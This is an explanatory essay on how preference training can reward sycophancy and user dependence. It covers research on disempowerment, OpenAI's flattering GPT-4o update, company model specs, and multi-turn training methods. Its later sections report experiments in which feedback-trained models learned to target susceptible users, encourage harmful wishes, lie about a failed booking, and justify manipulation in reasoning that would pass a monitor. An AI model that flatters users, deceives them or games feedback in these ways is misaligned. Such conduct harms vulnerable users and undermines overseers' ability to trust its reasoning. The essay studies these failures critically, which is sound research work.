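Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of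 those about software.

The nightly question closely resembles some of these conversations. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked questions like "does he love me" and accepted the assistant's verdict on their partner. In reply A (comfort alone), the assistant also claims to know what a partner feels, though one such reply would not make a severe case.

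Thumbs ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern also held within subject areas, so better ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as users who had sent a message written by the assistant and came back to say they regretted it, for example because "it wasn't me". Conversations with such signs of distorted actions or value judgements were rated well below average, but those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs were still rated above average. A plausible explanation is that people can recognise a message they wish they hadn't sent, but a false belief seems true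 to the person who holds it.

The low ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the classifier identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and someone who complains in a conversation is likely to give it a thumbs-down. The rating also covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Still, the potential for disempowerment didn't lower users' ratings, as it should have if it had bothered them at the time.

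In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Does a preference model reward disempowerment?

High ratings from users would matter less if the preference model scored replies differently than users do. To test whether it did, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a disempowering reply, for example with a request to confirm a suspicion. They had another model, instructed to behave badly, answer each one ten times, and kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering replies.

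Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus classified every reply. If the user left a value judgement to the assistant, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but refusing, pointing the user back to their own values or asking for their consent did not. By this standard, reply B (comfort and a question back) would probably do better than reply A.

The researchers used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They compared it with two artificial selectors, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever possible and one that chose them whenever possible. If half of the possible replies to a conversation were disempowering and eight were sampled independently, the first selector would return a disempowering reply in 1 of 256 attempts on average, and the second in 255.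 A selector whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would return such a reply half the time, however many samples it had.

The real preference model behaved much like this last selector. The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the number of samples grew. More selection should have raised that share if the model's training had rewarded disempowerment, and lowered it if the training had penalised it. On these conversations, it is therefore more accurate to say that the preference model did not account for the harm than that it rewarded it.

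This doesn't make the preference model safe. If its scores neither reward nor penalize disempowering replies, any disempowering tendencies the policy has from earlier training can persist. The model could also score disempowering replies higher in some conversations and lower in others, with the differences canceling out in the average.

Sharma and colleagues warn that their grader was noisy. It sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, or only because one version of the same advice added a phrase like "but you know best". They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than measured. Random errors could also have concealed a weak preference. The 360 conversations were synthetic and chosen to provoke bad replies, so they show something about how this preference model scores replies, but not how often that scoring would make a difference in ordinary use.

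### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Including users' ratings directly in the reward can work against users' interests, as an update to GPT-4o showed. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. By OpenAI's own account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, the company added instructions to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

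The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users can favour agreeable replies.

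A small change in how the signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose that a primary signal, unlike the raters in the running example, scores reply B 0.3 points above reply A, while user ratings score A 0.5 points above B. If the developer adds the ratings at half weight, B still leads by 0.05. At a weight of 0.7, A leads by 0.05. If both replies are equally likely at the start and β is 0.02, the optimal policy's odds shift from twelve to one for B to twelve to one for A.

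OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because the company used approval to judge the model as well as to train it. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

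In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is close to the third premise, from a developer with access to the data. But OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account also gives some credit to ordinary reward training, since the primary signal had been restraining sycophancy. And the update led to a public backlash, so many people objected to flattery once they recognised it, even though users in the trial had liked the model. (The later changes that developers made to preference training are a separate matter.)

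### Is it paternalistic to overrule approval?

Suppose the user who asks every night knows that the assistant has never met their partner. They want comfort and sleep better after getting it, and a question back would only annoy them. A developer that trains the assistant to give reply B anyway is putting its own idea of a good life ahead of the user's.

The evidence partly supports this objection. The measured harms of sycophantic advice over three weeks were small, and users' emotional well-being was no worse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They didn't claim that its advice was more useful, so they may have knowingly chosen company, which is a legitimate thing to want from a conversation.

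People also choose to defer to others, as patients do to doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and suggest that the high ratings they found could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also don't count every lost skill as a harm, since someone who relies on satellite navigation loses little if they can't steer by the stars. By their definition, an assistant risks disempowering users if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give users more control over the assistant's behaviour where this is safe and feasible.

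But a thumbs-up doesn't show that a user chose to defer to the assistant. The users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs rated the conversations that misled them above average, presumably because they believed the assistant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who talked to the sycophantic model often called it objective or honest, about as often as other participants said this of the critical model. If someone asks for an honest outside opinion and unknowingly gets sycophantic agreement, the assistant hasn't respected their preference. Users who regret sending a message on the assistant's advice are also judging the result by their own standards, not a developer's.

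Relying on approval alone would still be paternalistic, because pooled votes impose the majority's favourite reply on everyone else. Letting people choose between styles would help, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to prevent the effects on relationships. Their participants had only three short exchanges with each model before choosing, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether warnings about long-term effects would change people's choices. Until someone tests this, the 54.6 per cent is better evidence of what people enjoy than of what they would choose if they knew the likely consequences.

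The objection therefore counts against developers replacing users' preferences with their own, but it doesn't make approval a reliable measure of users' interests. It also allows an assistant to ask the worried user whether they want comfort or help thinking the question through, and to give comfort if they choose it. On the fortieth night, the assistant would have to ask again and mention the previous thirty-nine nights for the choice to remain informed.

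## What developers now add to preference training

The fourth premise is that if approval is a poor guide to people's longer-term interests, no other part of training makes up for it. This was nearly true of InstructGPT, whose reward came entirely from human comparisons, apart from the KL penalty. Leading developers now combine comparisons with several other signals, and some of their work explicitly addresses dependence.

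A company worried about users becoming dependent on its model can test for dependence, train the model to reply better when a conversation shows signs of it, or reward replies based on how the user fares over the following weeks. Testing helps only if someone acts on the results. Rewarding later outcomes would supply the signal that preference training lacks, but better replies to visible signs may still prevent much of the harm.

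### Signals beyond human votes

OpenAI described its usual training procedure when it explained the failed GPT-4o update of April 2025. It fine-tunes a base model on good replies written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists further next-token training on synthetic documents, such as stories about Claude; training to imitate an AI that behaves well; and reinforcement learning for both skill and character.

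Synthetic data are examples that a model writes. A developer can give a model a written rule and a situation, ask for good replies, discard the poor ones and fine-tune on the rest. This helps with situations that human data rarely cover. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had no reason to play a worried user asking the same question for the fortieth night, but a model can write thousands of versions of that conversation. However, the simulated user may not behave as a real one would.

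AI graders extend the constitutional method of 2022, in which a model chose between two replies under one short principle. A grader can instead check a single reply against several written criteria and add up points. Suppose a developer awards 2 points for comforting the user, 2 for claiming nothing about the partner that the assistant can't know, and 3 for encouraging the user to trust their own judgement. Reply A (comfort alone) gets 2 points and reply B (comfort and a question back) gets 7. If the developer multiplies the points by a weight w and adds them to the raters' scores, the totals are

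A: 0.85 + 2w

B: 0 + 7w

B wins once w is above 0.17, so a few written lines can overturn the preference of a clear majority of raters. But someone has to think of the criterion and choose its weight, and the grader has no more information than a human rater about what happens after the response.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program computes the reward, for example by running tests on the model's code. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before the tests run, and the result determines the reward for all of them. So developers can train language models on tasks much longer than a single reply when there is a reliable check at the end. No program can check whether someone has become too dependent on an assistant, and a model's success at mathematics or coding is little evidence either way.

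Open projects such as Olmo 3 release their training data, so outsiders can count how much of it has more than one turn. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the kinds of training they use, but not the full data mixture or how they weight conflicting signals. Without that weighting, outsiders can't tell whether a criterion about dependence has a large effect or almost none.

### What the companies ask of their models

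Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

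Anthropic also lists behaviour that people often see as corrosive, including flattery, fostering isolation and "enabling unhealthy patterns". The last item goes beyond the principles Anthropic used to compare replies in 2022.

The same passage describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, which is partly why Anthropic is wary of fixed rules. It warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. Referring the user to a therapist every night would therefore be a poor response. On the first night, Claude could comfort the user, as long as it didn't vouch for the partner. By the fortieth, if it could see the earlier chats, it could reasonably suspect a habit that the user wouldn't endorse.

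OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), include a section on respecting real-world ties, under which the assistant should support people's connections with others and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. A year later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

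According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new section of the spec covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. The model needs that history to notice that someone has asked the same question many times.

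In the new Spec, OpenAI also criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think again. For example, the model can mention that the user might regret sending an angry email, then leave the decision to them.

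Reply B fits this well because it helps the user think without deciding for them. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A user could therefore presumably ask for comfort alone. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The nightly question is a difficult case because respecting tonight's request and strengthening the user's ability to cope may require different replies.

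### From a document to a model's behaviour

Publishing such a document doesn't change a model. Its content can affect behaviour in four ways:

1. The developer includes the document, and other texts about it, in next-token training, so the model learns its content.
2. A model with the document in its context writes example conversations. The developer fine-tunes on these without the document, so that the trained model behaves this way unprompted.
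3. A grader with the document in its context scores or ranks replies, and reinforcement learning uses the results as a reward.
4. The developer puts instructions based on the document into the system prompt, which involves no training.

There is good evidence that Anthropic trains Claude on the text of its constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. The constitution that Anthropic then published is more than 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic also says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible replies.

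In 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that combines examples and grading. A model received safety rules along with a request and reasoned about the rules before answering. A second model, which also had the rules, filtered out poor answers. OpenAI fine-tuned on the remaining reasoning and answers with the rules removed from the prompt, then used a grader with access to the rules during reinforcement learning. According to Newsroom America, the company is exploring new training methods for the values in the 2026 Spec and plans to share results later, so how the new guidance on agency enters training is not yet public.

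A model may also learn a rule but not follow it. Similarly, models in Tang and colleagues' tests often gave in to a user while their reasoning still contained the correct position. Anthropic writes that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI, quoted by Constantin, likewise admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

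A developer could measure the effect of the passage on reliance by training two copies of a model, one with the passage and one without, and comparing how they treat users who show signs of dependence. Neither company's document reports such a comparison. The documents are good evidence of what the companies want, but much weaker evidence of how their models behave with a user who has returned every night for weeks.

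### OpenAI's update on emotional reliance

Work on specific kinds of conversation provides more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists emotional reliance among the areas the company was working on. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that more than 170 mental health experts contributed to the project and that replies falling short of the desired behaviour became 65 to 80 per cent less common.

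OpenAI is concerned about exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Daily use or fondness for the assistant would not meet this definition, and the user who asks the nightly question might not either if the rest of their life is unaffected. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it, and OpenAI trained the model to discourage it.

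Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the rates at which the model met OpenAI's standards before and after the update:

| Kind of conversation | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |

These rates come from difficult test conversations, so they don't mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. They do suggest that the earlier training largely missed the problem. The rate of good replies about suicide and self-harm, which developers had worked on for longer, started much higher. The two versions were only seven weeks apart, so a developer can change this behaviour quickly once it has decided what a good reply looks like.

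OpenAI wrote the definition, trained the model to meet it and tested the result. It says language models graded the test by checking whether each output broke the company's policies. If the definition leaves out a kind of dependence, the test will probably miss it too. OpenAI also had clinicians rate replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and they found 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o. This isn't directly comparable with the rise from 50 to 97 per cent, which used a different older model as the baseline, but it is a more modest result from judges who should know more about dependence.

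A test of relational harm would also need to report how failures are distributed across users, because different distributions can produce the same average score of 97 per cent. If the failures are spread evenly, a user who returns every night gets a poor reply about once a month, which may do little harm. If they are concentrated on certain users, three in a hundred could get a poor reply every night.

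OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Tracking that share after each update would come closer to measuring outcomes than grading replies does, although the share could also fall because attached users had moved to another app. OpenAI has continued to test replies, and Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on the company's internal tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. It attributes part of OpenAI's approach to "safe completion" training, which aims to balance helpfulness and safety.

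### Anthropic's training against flattering advice

Anthropic addressed relational conduct by trying to reduce sycophancy. It sampled one million Claude.ai conversations to study how people seek personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of the conversations about relationships, which had more sycophantic conversations than any other subject. The company identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter people and used them to create synthetic data on relationship advice, which it used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

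Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when it gave relationship advice. The rate also fell in other subjects, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to give relationship advice. This is encouraging because developers can't write examples for every situation. But if the starting rate was 25 per cent, about one relationship conversation in eight would still contain sycophantic advice.

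The training data would probably make reply A to the nightly question less likely, because A tells a worried person what they want to hear. But the improvement is in what Claude tells people, not in what happens to their relationships. Anthropic says that what good guidance means and how to measure it are open questions.

The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that only preference votes determine how an assistant treats a dependent user. OpenAI trained its model to respond differently to signs of exclusive attachment, and Anthropic trained directly against a kind of flattery that raters often reward. A narrower version of the premise is still true, because both companies rely on someone's judgement of which replies will help. Neither describes a reward that depends on whether the user is coping better a month later.

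### System cards and outside tests

Developers usually report safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards include tests of user wellbeing and multi-turn conversations, and the results have not improved steadily. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on its tests of usage policy, wellbeing, child safety and bias. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with the problem, and the company said it was working to address it in training for future models.

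Changing the system prompt is quick, but it protects only people who use that product. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own instructions and might leave the warning out. In the card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic again credits the system prompt with improving how the model handled harm on Claude.ai. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Tests of single replies therefore can't replace tests of whole conversations, even when the same company runs both.

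OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, are more favourable. OpenAI reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. It also improved on severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Such cases are closer to relational harm than requests for help with a bank robbery are, because the judge has to consider more than the latest message. In the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and this applies equally to tests of wellbeing. Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and these results can't be assumed to hold for them.

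Multi-turn tests normally cover a single conversation, so they miss patterns across conversations, such as a user opening a new chat every night. Developers could test for this without following real people by giving the model a record of thirty-nine earlier visits and checking whether the record changes its reply on the fortieth. A pass would show that the model can notice the pattern, but not that its reply helps.

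Researchers outside the companies have tested related behaviour. Tang and colleagues used 25-turn arguments to measure resistance to pressure, and Kirk and colleagues measured warmth with scores for relationship-seeking. Neither test measures how a model treats someone who already depends on it. The companies' own tests come closer to measuring this, and the companies also have records of users who return for months. An outside group that wants to know what happens to such users has to recruit its own participants, as Kirk and colleagues did, and follow them long enough to find out.

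## Training on whole conversations and on relational goals

OpenAI and Anthropic now train against some replies that encourage dependence, but replies are still judged without information about what later happens to the user. RLHF and DPO may be able to handle only single replies, or they may also work with longer stretches of conversation or a goal that mentions dependence, in which case the gap comes from the data and goals developers choose.

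On paper, the methods extend easily. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, write the objective for a conversation of T turns as

objective = average of (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)

where each u is the value of one turn, and the user's next message can depend on the model's last reply. The value can stand for correct facts, safety, user satisfaction or success at a task. The formula works with any of these, so the developer has to choose.

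### Comparing finished conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons between complete conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They argue that a rater often can't judge a reply before seeing what follows. When a chatbot knows too little to answer well, asking the user a question may be better than answering, but that depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Reply B to the nightly question (comfort and a question back) is hard to rate for this reason.

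Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), does without Bradley–Terry scores. A preference model reads two finished conversations that began in the same way and estimates the probability that the first is better. Preferences can therefore run in a circle, which a single score per conversation can't represent. The aim is a policy that no rival beats:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over all rivals π′ of P(π beats π′)

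Any policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can win more than half the time against every policy, but π* wins at least half the time against each of them. As in RLHF, there is a KL penalty. For a whole conversation, it is the sum of the penalties for the model's replies, averaged over conversations. The user's messages add nothing to the penalty, because the user responds to a given conversation in the same way whichever model produced it.

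One round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy holds two complete conversations from the same starting point.
2. The preference model reads both and estimates which is better.
3. A value function estimates, at each turn, how likely the conversation was to win, which gives each reply its advantage.
4. The program makes replies with a positive advantage more probable, subject to the KL penalty.
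5. The next round begins with the updated policy, which again competes against itself.

In the exact version of the algorithm, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(αη) × π_old(y | x)^(1 − αη) × exp( η × Q(x, y) )

α is the KL penalty weight and η is the step size. Q is the probability that the finished conversation wins if the model gives reply y now, minus the KL penalties from this turn on. A reply can therefore become more probable because of where it leads, even if it looks worse than the alternative at the time. Lang and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the best policy under the KL penalty, and use an approximation for neural networks.

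If a developer treated the 20 nights of the earlier calculation as one conversation, and the judge at the end knew how the user was coping, Q for reply A (comfort alone) on the first night would include its negative effects on the other 19. RLHF can be extended in the same way by training a reward model on finished conversations, because the mathematics of preference training doesn't restrict it to single replies.

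### A teacher and a car dealer

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on a task in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, and the teacher doesn't know in advance which one. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example dialogues, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play both parts. In one dialogue, a teacher who insists on lecturing tells an anxious student, "It's your own fault if you don't understand."

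They also trained a single-turn version with RLHF. Its judge compared two replies at a time, and they instructed it to consider each reply's effect on the overall conversation. The table gives the results, judged by Gemini Ultra, for a variant of MTPO that generates conversations with a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

| Share of comparisons won | Models with 770 million parameters | Models with 3 billion parameters |
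|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

(The range reflects a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

In another single-turn version, the researchers continued the conversation from each of the two replies and labelled the replies by comparing how the conversations ended. With a smaller model as the judge, this version did no better than the first, winning 48.5 per cent of comparisons against it, and it lost to MTPO in 63 per cent. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they show where a reply led under the old policy, and the policy changes during training. Labelling each reply by a forecast of its outcome may therefore be a poor substitute for training on how conversations actually turn out.

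The evidence is limited because the models were tiny by current standards, the student was simulated, and Gemini Ultra supplied the dialogues, the training labels and the final evaluations. Gemini's instructions described good teaching as clear, enthusiastic and open to questions, and nobody tested the student afterwards. The experiment therefore extended evaluation from single replies to whole conversations, but still relied on a model's rating of the text.

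In a second experiment, the model played a car dealer trying to get the highest sale price. MTPO, which learned from preferences alone, averaged 58.6 on the price measure, about the same as the 58.4 that ordinary reinforcement learning reached using the prices themselves. Training on whole conversations makes a model better at steering them, whether or not this serves the person it is talking to, who in this case is a customer paying a higher price.

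### DPO over several turns

Extending DPO to whole conversations takes more work. In the ordinary loss, the term with Z cancels because both replies share a context, but two conversations soon diverge, so the terms no longer cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) restates the problem so that Z is the same at every turn. This is not enough when the conversations differ in length. If the better one has eight turns and the worse one five, 3β ln Z is left over. The paper removes this remainder by adjusting for length.

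The resulting loss also gives later turns less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives the last of ten turns about 6 per cent of the weight of the first. That may suit training an agent whose early mistakes ruin a task, but it is less suitable for addressing habits that form slowly.

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, avoid the remainder by comparing segments of equal length:

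loss = −ln σ( sum over the turns of the segment of [ r̂(better segment) − r̂(worse segment) ] )

where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward for the model's reply at that turn. They choose the segments in three steps. GPT-4o reads a failed conversation and identifies the turn where the model went wrong. The model then replays the conversation five times from there, and the researchers keep the best result if it improves on the original. Finally, GPT-4o picks out the stretch that made the difference.

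This procedure addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out which replies were responsible for a result. If a developer labels a whole conversation as worse, training also makes the good replies in it less likely. A conversation may also have gone better only because the other person was more cooperative.

Ma and colleagues tested their method on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played negotiations and other social tasks. GPT-4o rates how far the model achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship fares, from −5 to 5. The figures below average both ratings over three conversation partners, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

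| Training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation of good conversations | 5.16 |
| … then DPO on single turns | 5.34 |
| … then DPO on whole conversations, two methods | 5.43 and 5.45 |
| … then DPO on segments | 5.63 |

Training on whole conversations instead of single turns gained about 0.1 points, and choosing the right segment added nearly twice that. These results come from one test run, although the methods ranked similarly with a second model. A more recent paper, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), still describes DPO on whole trajectories as giving only coarse supervision.

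Finding the faulty turn works only when a particular turn is at fault. If a user has asked for reassurance on forty nights and received it each time, no single night is the mistake. GPT-4o would have to pick one more or less arbitrarily, or the developer would have to treat all forty nights as one segment and accept a coarse training signal.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep the single reply as the thing that receives a score but base the score on simulated continuations. After each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns. The reply's reward is

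average over the continuations of (task success − cost of length + rating for interactivity)

A language model rates interactivity, and a length penalty discourages conversations that take the user a long time to read. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model makes several assumptions and writes incorrect code. The trained model first asks about the user's requirements and then writes correct code, although a judge rating only its first reply scores it lower than the untrained model's.

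Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents, code and mathematics. They compared it with the same model under instructions to ask questions where helpful:

| | Prompted to ask questions | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the target | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on documents | 62 | 92 |

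On the document task, they also trained versions whose reward came only from the current reply. Looking one to three turns ahead gave better results on every measure, and they chose two turns to balance performance against computation. Like Lang's, this comparison isolates the effect of how far ahead the reward looks, which the tests of finished models couldn't do.

In a study with 201 people who wrote a document with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the trained model can ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked a clarifying question for 53 per cent of ambiguous inputs, up from 16 per cent, but it answered only 72 per cent of clear inputs directly, down from 90 per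 cent.

Such a reward might well favour reply B, since a question often makes the next two turns more useful. But the simulation would end before the following night, and the rating for interactivity could favour an assistant that a lonely user finds hard to leave. The penalty for length works against this. Wu and colleagues wanted efficient help with tasks, and their reward is sensible for that purpose. A developer who used it for emotional support would need to replace task success with some measure of how the user is coping.

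### The shortage of long-term labels

Simulated users make multi-turn training practical, but their behavior depends entirely on the simulator's training data and instructions. Although a language model can imitate someone who asks for reassurance, nobody has shown that it can predict whether a chatbot's replies in January will make that person more anxious in March. If the simulator gets such effects wrong, the policy will learn behavior that suits the simulator rather than real people.

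Human labels cost more for whole conversations than for single turns, and AI labels are less reliable. For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 sets of human preferences on both single turns and whole conversations that mix text and images. AI raters agreed with people on about 60 per cent of judgements about single turns and on a markedly smaller share of those about whole conversations. Reward models also learned the turn-level preferences more easily. Tasks that involve images may be harder to judge than plain chat, but these results suggest that it is risky to have a language model rate months of use.

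Real outcomes are also hard to turn into preference pairs, because a pair needs two continuations of the same context. A simulator can replay a conversation to produce both, but a real user can't live through the same month twice, once with each reply. The developer has to give different replies to different people and compare the averages, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial of warmer and colder models. Such a trial can identify a trait to discourage, but it can't supply the labels for thousands of individual contexts that RLHF and DPO use.

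### Feedback from susceptible users

Users' own ratings are cheaper to collect and more plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what can happen when a developer trains a model on them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had language models play the users in about 128,000 opening situations. According to the shorter account in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the simulated user rated each reply on a ten-point scale. The researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, trained the model on these with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

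| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
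| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly.

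A small minority is enough because the model can treat people differently. Suppose that the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible rate encouragement at +1 and everyone else rates it at −1. A model that had to treat everyone alike would average −0.96 by encouraging them, so it would learn not to. A model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the susceptible users, earning the +1 ratings and avoiding the −1 ratings. RLHF's optimal policy allows this, since its formula sets the probabilities of responses separately for each context. A user who writes that they can't sleep without hearing that their partner loves them has given the model a cue that they are susceptible.

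Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. They mixed Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the PKU-SafeRLHF data into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell, but scores on standard safety tests improved. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the harmful behaviour, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores were no worse than before training.

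When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user's well-being. A developer who checks such reasoning for manipulation could conclude that there was none.

This was a test of what could go wrong, and the researchers designed the feedback to make it possible. They describe the harmful-advice setting as unrealistic, and no real people took part. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether an answer was correct. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update followed five months later, though the company reported no targeting of particular users. Paid raters offer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. This may partly explain why the Anthropic preference model that Sharma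 and colleagues tested in 2026 neither favored nor penalized disempowering replies.

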